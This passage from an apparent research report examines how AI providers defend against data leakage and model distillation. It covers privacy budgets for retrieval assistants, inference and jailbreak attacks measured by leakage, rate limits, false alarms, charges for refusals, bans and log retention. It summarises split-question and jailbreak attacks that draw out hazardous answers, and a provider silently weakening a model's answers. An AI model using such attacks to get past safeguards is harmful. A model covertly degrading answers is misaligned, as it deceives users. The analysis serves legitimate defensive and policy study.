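The database could instead check each new question against its earlier answers and refuse if the combination would reveal someone's value. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example in which the refusal itself reveals the values. A questioner asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The largest number would reveal an individual value only if it were 5, because then all three must be 5, so the questioner now knows all three numbers. A content filter's refusals can leak information in much the same way.

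Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing in 2005. The program decides whether to answer without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the questioner already has. The questioner could predict every refusal, and so learns nothing new from one. In the example, the program would always refuse to give the largest number after giving the sum, even if the numbers were 1, 4 and 10, because three equal numbers could have the same sum.

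This makes the program refuse many harmless questions. In another of Shmatikov's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the database must not reveal any of them to within 1. A total of 0 for any group would reveal that everyone in it has a 0. A program that can't use the total when deciding whether to answer would therefore have to refuse every request for one, so a usable version has to accept a small risk of a leak.

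*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* comes closer to a budget for each user. Its software estimates what each outside questioner knows, updates the estimate after every answer, and refuses to answer when doing so would reveal too much. One rule for bank records is that nobody may become more than 0.01% certain of the exact amount of a transaction. The software needs a good initial estimate of what the questioner knows, which is difficult for a company assistant because some employees will already have heard rumours.

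### A price for each answer

Differential privacy avoids having to guess what the questioner knows. It adds random noise and limits how much any one record can affect the output. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of its use in document-connected assistants, gives the standard definition. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs S,

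Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The program would have been almost as likely to give the same answer without that record. The number ε limits the difference in likelihood, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Lower values give more privacy.

The composition rule makes a budget possible, because the costs of successive answers add up:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital's collection includes a particular patient's record. If δ is 0, the answers can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. At a cost of 0.1 per answer, the questioner's certainty could rise this far:

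| Answers | Total ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

If the hospital sets a budget of 1, each user gets ten answers. After that, the system must refuse, answer from public knowledge alone, or repeat an earlier answer. Repeating an answer uses none of the budget because it reveals nothing new. A refusal doesn't reveal anything either, since it depends only on how many answers the user has had.

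A more careful calculation can sometimes fit more answers into the same budget. For 100 answers at ε = 1 each, Zhang gives a total of about 83.5 instead of 100, if a tiny δ is accepted. But the saving almost disappears when ε is 3 or more per answer, as it is for most document-connected assistants in the research.

### From totals to sentences

A typical system makes a written answer private by splitting the retrieved documents into groups, running the model once on each group and choosing the next word by a vote, with random noise added to the counts. One document can change only one vote, so the answer keeps only what many documents have in common. This suits a question about the side effects patients usually report. But if only one document says when the Alden lease ends, an assistant with strict privacy settings couldn't reliably give the date even to the facilities manager.

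The privacy guarantees reported for such systems often cover only one answer. At ε = 10 per answer, a common setting, the total for 100 answers is ε = 1,000, which gives no practical protection.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, reduced the total ε by tracking privacy loss per document instead of per question. Each document has its own privacy budget, which shrinks only when a question draws on that document. Once the budget runs out, the system stops using the document. The system answered 100 questions within a total ε of 10, whereas adding up a separate loss for every question took more than 1,000 to reach similar quality. In most cases, the answers were better than those of a model with no documents, though that is a weak baseline. The three models tested were also old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

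In the main tests, each document could serve only one question. The table shows how many of the documents retrieved were truly among the 50 most relevant, with two ways of deciding which documents are relevant enough to use:

| Questions | Same cut-off for every question | Cut-off adapted to each question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (unrelated) | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| Trivia (unrelated) | 72.2% | 94.6% |
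| Chains of related questions | 17.6% | 40.7% |

Related questions did badly because they need the same documents, which earlier questions had already used up. An honest researcher who studies one subject in depth would therefore lose the most. Noise in the adapted cut-off was a small part of the problem, since removing it raised the last figure only to 43.5%. Letting each document serve five questions improved retrieval considerably but multiplied the total ε by five.

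Zhang, who also worked on *Private-RAG*, calculates how quickly documents run out if each can be used to answer only one question. A document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being used up after about 70 questions. One relevant to a quarter of questions reaches that point in fewer than three, so a company's most useful documents would be used up on the first morning.

Other designs use the privacy budget differently. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) privately selects a few keywords from the documents and has the model write its answer from those. According to Zhang, this method starts to outperform a model without documents at an ε of about 2 per answer. But noise can make the retrieved material less useful and the model more likely to invent facts.

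A company can also make a private synthetic copy of its documents and use only the copy, so that privacy is lost only once, when the copy is made. *ScoreShield* (2026) notes that people can then ask any number of questions without further privacy loss. But the copy may not contain the facts they need. Wu and colleagues tested one method of making such copies, and in many settings the answers were worse than with no documents, even at ε = 200. They think the method imitated the general character of the documents but lost the facts.

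Even the successful results come with a weak guarantee. An ε of 10 lets the answers multiply the odds by about 22,000. Zhang found no justification for this value based on real deployments, and concludes that it reflects where the methods become useful. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that used 30 questions per document to find out whether the document was in a medical store. Their protection reduced the attack's AUC from about 0.6 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the guarantee would have allowed an AUC of 0.99995, so a better attack might still succeed.

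### What safe answers let someone infer

These methods protect documents, but a model's own knowledge can also be the target. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied attackers who infer a forbidden answer from permitted ones. They measured how much more confident the attacker became in the correct answer:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

If an attacker starts with a 25% chance of guessing the answer to a four-choice question and ends up 90% confident, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(3.6), or about 1.15. A rise from 0.25% to 0.9% has the same ratio but a leakage of only about 0.01, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

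On hazardous biology questions, leakage averaged 0.95 for attacks that split the question into parts and 0.43 for a jailbreak method that used the same attacking model. A typical attack took six exchanges. A safety filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per split-question attack and 1.15 per jailbreak. The models tested are old, but the leakage measure applies to any model.

To cap this leakage, Glukhov and colleagues propose refusing at random. The system gives its real answer with probability

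t = allowed leakage per answer / worst possible leakage per answer

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 1 unit and the provider allows a total of 1 unit over ten questions, or 0.1 per question. The system then answers only one question in ten. Glukhov and colleagues prove that honest users lose the same share of the benefit wherever the provider applies this rule. They also prove a broader trade-off for any defence that caps leakage in this sense: the closer an honest user's question is to the forbidden one, the less the system can tell them. Their experiments tested the attacks, not the random refusals.

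Adding up the leakage from separate answers can also underestimate the total leakage, so the bound that Glukhov and colleagues derive for several answers includes an extra term for dependence between them. In the college database, neither total alone reveals much about Dodd's salary, but together they give it exactly. A budget that measured the leakage from each total separately would record almost none. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its noise limits what any combination of answers can reveal about one record.

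### What counts as one unit of information?

For free text, the provider needs a way to measure how much each answer reveals. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for a related problem, in which a user wants help from a cloud model without revealing a private document to it. The ledger records, in nats, how far the document moves the answer away from what the system would have written without the document. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats.

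The researchers tested the ledger on school maths problems, with the numbers hidden from the cloud model. A small model on the user's device, which could see the numbers, solved 41% of the problems by itself and 83% with the cloud model's help when no budget was set. The answers then used 52 to 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers, while a budget of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain. So a budget that allows one ordinary solution would also allow at least three six-digit codes.

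How much an answer counts towards a user's limit also has little to do with how much damage it does. Suppose an assistant without access to the board paper would answer "yes" half the time when asked whether Alden is closing. A definite "yes" then counts for only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a long, harmless summary of the maintenance calendar could count for a hundred times more. The company could give more weight to answers about closures, but only if it knew in advance that closures were sensitive.

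Deciding what the budget protects is equally hard. Most private retrieval methods protect one document at a time, but Zhang points out that one person may appear in many. For a patient with 20 records, a guarantee of ε = 10 per record weakens to ε = 200 for the patient. Likewise, if the decision to close Alden affected ten documents, its guarantee would weaken to ε = 100.

Showing sources breaks the guarantee. If the assistant displays an identifiable document, anyone who sees it knows that it is in the store, however much noise the system added to the answer. The company would have to hide or disguise the sources, which would make it harder for employees to check the assistant's answers.

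### Who shares the budget?

If each account has its own budget, colluding accounts can pool their answers. Fifty accounts with a budget of ε = 1 each would have a combined budget of ε = 50. The provider therefore still has to link the accounts, which is difficult for the same reasons as in anomaly detection. Inside a company, colleagues with separate accounts can also share answers with each other.

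A budget attached to each document, like that of Wu and colleagues, closes this gap because questions use up the document's budget no matter who asks them. But one heavy user can then use up the budgets of documents that others need, and a saboteur could do so deliberately. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when someone keeps asking the same question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest reusing old answers, which would help with repeated questions but less with new ones about the same document.

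| Type of cap | What fifty colluding accounts gain | What happens to a heavy honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit per account | Fifty times as many answers | Has to wait |
| Leakage budget per account | Fifty times the budget | Gets refusals or general answers |
| Leakage budget per document | Nothing extra | Uses up documents for everyone |
| Private synthetic copy | Nothing extra | Can keep asking, but may not find the facts |

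A payroll analyst who asks 50 questions a day would use up a budget of ten answers within hours. The company could renew the budget every month, but a monthly budget of 1 adds up to 12 over a year. Renewal makes most sense for information that soon goes out of date, such as the date of the Alden closure, and less sense for medical histories, which stay sensitive for much longer.

The company could instead exempt people from the budget for documents they have permission to read. This would solve the problem for the analyst, whose job involves payroll records. But the employee who worked out the Alden plan may well have had permission to read the lease, the maintenance calendar and the job advertisements, in which case the budget would not have applied to that employee either.

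### How rate limits compare

A rate limit is a crude leakage budget that charges the same for every answer. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the basic bound:

information obtained ≤ T × C

where T is the number of answers and C is the most that one answer can convey. A provider can enforce a limit on T without understanding any of the questions, which is a considerable advantage over every method above. But the limit protects a secret only if the secret is larger than T × C. The closure date is one of 365 days, or about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so nine answers that each reveal one bit are enough. A limit of ten questions a day would not delay the employee at all.

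Reducing C, the information each answer reveals, can achieve more than reducing T, the number of queries allowed. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information each answer revealed. Showing a model's reasoning or its word probabilities added about half a bit per query and cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. Hiding both would protect a provider far more than halving its daily query limit, but customers would lose information they may need.

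Rate limits are more useful against large targets, such as a document store that takes thousands of queries to copy. They also apply to distillation, where differential privacy would help very little because it hides the contribution of single records but preserves the general patterns that a laboratory copying a model's abilities wants.

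## What do false alarms cost legitimate users?

Most legitimate users will probably notice little of the monitoring. False alarms affect a minority whose ordinary work resembles extraction, especially teams that test models. The harm ranges from losing a few cents on a blocked request to losing access to a model that a business depends on. Providers have published error rates for some of their filters, but very little about the honest customers they have restricted or banned.

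### A million accounts, a hundred of them colluding

Suppose a service has one million accounts, 100 of which work for an extraction campaign. A detector catches 90% of the colluding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

In this example, fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts is colluding. Detecting every colluding account would add only ten true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000, about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, that when attacks are rare, the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does.

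| False-positive rate per account | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flagged accounts that are colluding | Chance of at least one false alarm for an honest account in a year of weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated as if each week's false alarms fell on customers at random. In practice, the same few customers would probably trigger the test repeatedly, and most would never trigger it.

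For about half its flags to be correct, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, which is the detection rate times the base rate. No experiment described so far has demonstrated a rate that low for whole accounts. Flags are more likely to be correct during a very large campaign. If 3,500 of the million accounts were colluding, as many as Alibaba used at its peak, about a quarter of the flags would be correct even at a 1% false-positive rate.

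Checking 10,000 false alarms by hand at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 60 people. A second test with the same error rates would in theory cut the false alarms to 100 and keep 81 of the 90 true ones, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A customer who runs the same benchmark every night will look unusual in both volume and content, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as payment records.

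### Requests, sessions and customers

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its reasoning-extraction classifier below 0.1%. That sounds better than the figures in the table, but it counts requests, not accounts. At 0.1%, a developer whose software sends 10,000 requests a day would get about ten wrong blocks every day. An agent that needs 100 requests to finish a task would run into at least one wrong block in about 10% of tasks:

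1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The number of false alarms can understate the harm to users. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an independent guide to errors by a different Anthropic filter, describes sessions in which the filter refused one message and then blocked every message after it.

Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of instructions for developers, lists common prompts that set off the reasoning filter. One is a request for structured output with a field called "reasoning", which a developer might include to check the model's work. If that field is in the template for every request, the filter could block all 10,000. The triggering words can also come from a tool description that somebody else wrote. These blocks may not be counted as false positives, because the requests did ask for the model's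 reasoning.

With an average of 0.1%, most customers could therefore have almost no trouble while a few are blocked completely. The share of customers wrongly blocked at least once in a month would be more informative.

### Who gets flagged

False alarms are best documented for teams that evaluate models. These teams send many similar questions automatically and save the answers, as an extractor would. Khilar simulated honest teams that ran GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. The early version of the detector flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. It flagged teams running MMLU, a test that covers dozens of subjects, in only 2% to 7% of weeks, because their questions didn't concentrate on one topic.

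The improved detector, hollowed selection, did no better with larger teams. On the 17 later weeks, it flagged every ten-account maths test and 34% of the three-account tests. Khilar measured the false-positive rate of about 2% on weeks with no such team added, so a provider with many business customers should expect a higher rate.

An unverified case from November 2026 fits this pattern. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trains no models but runs automated benchmarks whenever it changes its AI settings. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message or answer questions, and Anthropic had not commented two days later. In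 the same discussion, another user reported that a filter had flagged an agent for "reasoning extraction" while it worked on tax forms.

Academic researchers may have more trouble convincing a provider that their use is legitimate, because some of them do train models on other models' answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that this is common and that most people in the field consider it legitimate if the resulting model won't compete commercially. She expected many measures against distillation to flag legitimate activity too. Toner was on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now leads a research centre at Georgetown University.

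Companies that prepare for outages with automatic failover, which moves work to another account when one stops responding, attract no suspicion until the provider throttles them. Their work then shifts to other accounts, which usually makes them look like an extraction campaign, as in Khilar's simulations. They are therefore more likely to fail the throttling test than companies that wait for the account to recover.

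Alarms caused by students' homework deadlines should pass within days. The problem of shared network addresses lasts longer, because a test that treats each address as one user combines everyone in a hall of residence or an office. The combined traffic looks heavy, runs late into the night and comes from many kinds of software, which are some of the signs the security agencies associate with shared accounts.

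Security researchers and biologists mostly encounter filters against dangerous content, not extraction, but their experience shows how a cautious filter can disrupt legitimate work. At Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, Anthropic called its safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless technical work. The independent guide lists blocked tasks such as installing software on devices, routine system audits and securing one's own program. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, that nearly all his sessions switched to another model on the first message, even when he wrote only "hello!". This is one complaint in a weak source, but if it is accurate, he could not have avoided the problem by rewording his question.

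### From a reviewer's desk to a blocked request

The mildest response to an alarm is to have a person review the account before taking any action against it. If the alarm is false, the customer loses some privacy and may face a delay. Khilar recommends review before any enforcement. However, review is slow, and an extractor can continue while the account waits in a queue of 10,000.

Throttling slows extraction immediately and leaves an honest customer with a slower but working service. If the customer's product answers the public, however, the slowdown may make it unusable at busy times. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October defences, the company sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. A faulty template that sends the same request all night could be mistaken for repeated extraction attempts.

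Blocking a legitimate request does less harm if another model can answer it. Anthropic's API can automatically pass a refused request to another model, and the response names the model that answered. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model, so one false alarm may leave the customer with a weaker model for the rest of a task. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for requests blocked as reasoning extraction, so the developer has to reword the prompt and, if that fails, contact support.

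### Paying for a refusal

In June, a request that Anthropic blocked before the model wrote anything cost nothing and didn't use up the customer's rate limit, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*. On 24 September, 许 reports, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests where the filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Blocked requests now also count towards the rate limit. The charge depends on why the filter stopped the request:

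| Reason for the block | Charged before any output? | Honest work that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting reasoning | Yes | Asking for reasoning in a fixed format |
| Helping to develop competing AI models | Yes | Machine learning |
| Biological harm | Yes | Life sciences |
| Cyber harm | No | Cybersecurity |
| Other harms | No | Various |

If a filter interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the partial output, whatever the reason, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that output. Anthropic says it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which suggests that its cyber filter makes more mistakes than the three it charges for.

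The charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around the safeguards at scale. The providers' case is that free refusals let an attacker try again until something works. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

cost per success = c / p

In a hypothetical example, if the input for each request costs two cents, even when the request is refused, and one attempt in 500 succeeds, an attacker pays $10 per success and $10 million for a million successes. If refusals were free, the input for those million successes would cost only $20,000. An honest developer with ten wrongly blocked requests a day would pay 20 cents a day for them. On these numbers, charging for refusals burdens the attacker far more than the developer.

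Charging for refusals works less well against an attacker who is looking for one reliable technique. The 12,000 trials that one laboratory ran against Claude before its main campaign would have cost $240 at two cents each. Once the laboratory had a technique that usually worked, it would pay for few refusals. An attacker who uses a stolen API key pays nothing, because the bill goes to the key's owner. Tighter limits and bans probably matter more in both cases.

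Customers object more to paying for nothing than to the amount, especially when they get no explanation. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro charges for an entire refusal, including the model's reasoning, and doesn't label the answer as filtered. The user writes that the previous version blocked such requests for free. This is one customer's account, but if the label is missing, software may fail to recognise a refusal and store it as an ordinary answer, or repeat the request and incur a second charge.

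### Answers made worse on purpose

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the responses are less useful to the copier. An extractor who gets a refusal knows to change tactics, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may train on it. An honest customer flagged by mistake also gets the worse answer and is deceived in the same way.

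Anthropic had tried something similar three months before the advisory, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model gave weaker help with some requests without telling the user. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the target as suspected distillation. But *Behold Mythos!*, which quotes Anthropic's documentation for the model, says the restriction applied to work on building highly capable AI, such as designing training systems or specialised chips. Many people who do that work have no interest in copying Claude.

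Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The reaction was larger than that share would suggest because the affected users were largely researchers and developers who depend on accurate results. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile" and said it could silently damage many kinds of work, including his own. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised to send flagged requests visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

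A false alarm can do more harm when the provider quietly weakens an answer than when it refuses to give one. A user who gets a refusal can reword the question, complain or use another model, but one who gets a weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task, publish that as a benchmark result, or build something on faulty advice. Users who don't know that their answers were weakened have no reason to complain, so the provider doesn't learn about its mistake and undercounts its false positives.

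Visible safeguards, however, are easier to probe, and Anthropic warned that they might produce more false positives while it adjusted the classifiers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was working to reduce these as fast as possible. A provider that still wants to alter answers could do so only for accounts that reviewers have already linked to a campaign through payment or network evidence. At the 1% rate in the first table, automatically altering answers would mislead more than 100 honest customers for every colluding account.

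### Identity checks and bans

An identity check is less harsh than a ban because honest customers can clear themselves, but it still excludes people who can't produce the right documents or whose employer won't allow it. C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* reports that Anthropic tightened verification for educational and research access in February, so students and academics faced extra checks whether or not they had done anything unusual.

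A false alarm does the most harm when it leads to a ban. A company that has built its product on one model may have to stop serving its own customers until it wins an appeal or moves to another provider. Moving takes time because prompts and tests written for one model often need changes for another. Providers also share indicators of distillation with each other, so a false accusation by one might get the company banned by others.

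Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attack, 许 reports. That speed leaves little time for a careful review. It isn't clear how many of the banned customers were honest. As an illustration, if 1% of 30,000 bans were mistaken, 300 customers would have wrongly lost access. None of the companies that reported the 2026 campaigns seems to have published how many distillation bans its customers appealed or how many it reversed. Totals for all bans wouldn't help, because they mix distillers with spammers and fraudsters. Counting reversals would also miss some mistakes, since some honest customers leave without appealing.

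Well-documented wrongful bans for distillation are equally hard to find. The Hacker News post is an accusation without published evidence, and even if it is true, the benchmarks may not be the explanation. Several people who replied suspected a leaked API key. Anthropic's September report describes a market for stolen access, in which most keys come from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed them, for example in published code. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts.

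If an attacker extracts data with a stolen API key, a detector can correctly flag the traffic and the provider can still wrongly blame the customer. A false-positive rate calculated from traffic would not include this mistake. Replacing the key would stop the extraction without punishing the customer, so a provider should rule out theft before banning an established account.

### Changes for everyone

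Some defences cost honest developers money even without a false alarm, because they forbid a technique that both extractors and ordinary software use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains what developers must change now that the API ties Claude's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The API returns an error if their software edits anything that came before the reasoning.

Many legitimate applications edit earlier messages to shorten a long conversation and save money, insert reminders, or add and remove tools during a task. Their developers may have to rewrite them. Developers can instead tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but the model then works without it, which, according to the page, can significantly increase the amount of output the customer pays for. The rule on these edits covers everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models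 it covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most distillation.

On some models, reasoning also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. A company that switches to an unlinked account during an outage can continue, but the next answer may be slower and more expensive. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same organisation, so most large companies avoid this problem. It has also built replacements for the common edits. Leaving a conversation unchanged lowers costs because the API can reuse earlier work. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't need to change anything.

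The provider loses money as well. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Anthropic argues that the industry therefore has a reason to do nothing, since distillers pay and defences are expensive. That incentive is real, but Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise it if it wants credit for giving up the revenue. The token total doesn't show how much of the refused traffic came from honest customers.

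### Explanations and unmeasured costs

Providers have a reason to say little about why they flagged an account, because an extractor could use a precise explanation to work out what to change. But honest customers can't correct the requests that caused an alarm if they don't know which ones they were, and it is nearly impossible for them to prove that they haven't trained a model. A provider could name the period, the API key and the general type of traffic without revealing the threshold. An extractor would learn little from this, since it already knows what it sent, but a company with a stolen key or a badly worded template could find the cause within an hour.

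For now, customers have to prepare their own defence. Cornelißen recommends that a company keep separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, a log of which program sent what and why, and a second provider it has already tried. A firm that keeps a dated history of its test software can show that its benchmarks existed long before the accusation. The advice is sensible, but following it takes staff and money, so a small firm is less likely to be able to answer within 24 hours.

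Nobody seems to have measured the hours developers spend tracing a wrong block, the business a company loses during a mistaken ban, or the research people abandon for fear of being accused. There is also no published breakdown of errors by type of customer, which would show whether evaluation teams are wrongly flagged as often in practice as in Khilar's simulations.

A provider could learn some of the effects of false alarms on legitimate users without waiting for complaints by paying outside testers to open ordinary accounts and do honest work that resembles extraction. Testers might run a maths benchmark from ten accounts, switch accounts during an outage or share one address among 50 students. The staff who handle alarms would not know which accounts belonged to testers. The provider could then record how many of these accounts it restricted, how long each tester took to regain access,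 and how many never regained it.

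## What does logging cost users' privacy, and can monitoring work with less data?

The logs used to detect slow extraction also contain the questions of everyone else who uses the model. Most users will never set off an alarm, but a hacker, a reviewer or a court may still see what they wrote. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that AI conversations may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have".

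Providers need records of earlier questions to detect slow extraction, but data protection law requires them to delete data they no longer need. They can reduce this conflict by storing less revealing data instead of the full text, though every method makes some kind of extraction harder to detect.

### How long providers keep conversations

| Provider | Consumer chats | Business API, by default | With zero retention | Flagged content |
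|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No text after the request, with exceptions | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No text after the request, with exceptions | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Google (2025 policies) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 55 days | Available on some business services | Up to 3 years for consumer chats that a person has reviewed |
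| Microsoft (2025 policies) | 18 months | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can switch off abuse logs | Up to 30 days on the business API |

Exceptions to the default retention periods can matter more than the defaults. Anthropic's two-year and seven-year periods appear in both its consumer policy, *How long do you store my data?*, and its business policy, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats also agree to have those chats stored for up to five years, with directly identifying details removed. OpenAI sets no maximum retention period for logs it needs to protect its services or other people.

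Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers after processing the request. The provider has to approve the customer first, and there are exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under such an agreement, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them. Both companies also exclude some features, such as stored files.

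False alarms therefore also reduce privacy. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flagged about 10,000 honest accounts and 90 colluding ones. If the provider kept flagged text for two years instead of 30 days, it would hold some wrongly flagged customers' questions about 24 times as long. If it kept the scores for seven years, nobody could check whether they were right during the last five, because the text would already have been deleted.

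An extractor could also exploit the consumer policies by deleting chats every day. Providers erase a chat 30 days after the user deletes it, so they would hold only about a month of the extractor's text, apart from anything a classifier had already flagged. An ordinary user who never deletes chats may leave years of text in storage, so long default retention exposes careless honest users more than careful extractors.

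Employees have less control over their records, because their employer may also keep records of its own. Anthropic's service for corporate compliance teams keeps a log of account activity for six years. It also stores transcripts from the Claude programs on employees' computers for six years, unless the employer sets a shorter period or has a zero-retention agreement that covers those transcripts. If the drinks maker logged everything to catch the person asking about Alden, the log would also contain the union representative's questions about redundancy law.

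### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and later argued that ChatGPT users who had obtained those articles might be deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

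The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers, except for zero-retention traffic, which left no logs to preserve. OpenAI said that ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were also exempt. For everyone else, OpenAI would no longer necessarily erase a deleted chat within 30 days. One user asked to join the case and argued that the order amounted to a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected this because the order required a company to keep records for a lawsuit, not to monitor anyone. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data saved under the order.

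The parties next argued over who could read the logs. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose telephones the government secretly taps, and that removing identifying details and restricting access to the logs protected users enough.

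Removing names from a conversation helps, but it doesn't make the conversation anonymous. A job title was enough to identify the night-shift manager at Alden, and a long conversation can contain dozens of such details. The users in the sample had no part in the dispute. A provider that keeps text to detect extraction can't guarantee that only its security team will use it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long advised online services to log as little as possible, because a court can't obtain records that a company doesn't have. But a court can also order a company to stop deleting records, as the 2025 order did. A provider therefore protects users better by never writing their text to disk than by storing it and promising to delete it later.

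### What European law requires

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, use only as much as those purposes require and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days that a provider may keep a conversation. Any new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis, so a provider that stores questions to detect misuse can't simply decide later to use them for advertising.

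The most likely legal basis for security monitoring is the company's "legitimate interests". Regulators apply this in three steps: the interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and users' rights must not outweigh it. Preventing extraction should pass the first step easily. The second is harder, because processing isn't necessary if something less intrusive would work about as well. If a provider could catch the same campaigns with running totals, it would struggle to justify keeping full text for a year. Experiments on detectors therefore matter legally too, but few compare how much data each method needs.

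Regulators do accept keeping logs for long periods in some circumstances. In 2021 the French authority, CNIL, recommended that organisations normally keep security logs for between six months and a year. Its advice concerned records of who accessed a system, when, and what they did there, so it supports keeping account totals for that long much more strongly than keeping everyone's conversations. National employment law can add limits. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour.

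Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by software if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. A ban that deprives a freelance programmer of their income might be serious enough to qualify, but a brief slowdown is unlikely to be. The right belongs to individuals, so a company that loses its account can't rely on it directly.

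In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, producing a suspicion score that leads almost automatically to a ban could also be an automated decision, even if a human reviewer approves every alarm.

Privacy can also conflict with fairness. If no one at the provider may read a customer's conversations, staff can't properly review a disputed ban unless the customer hands over the text. This makes it harder for them to discover that the customer did nothing wrong.

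### Identity documents, shared lists and strangers' questions

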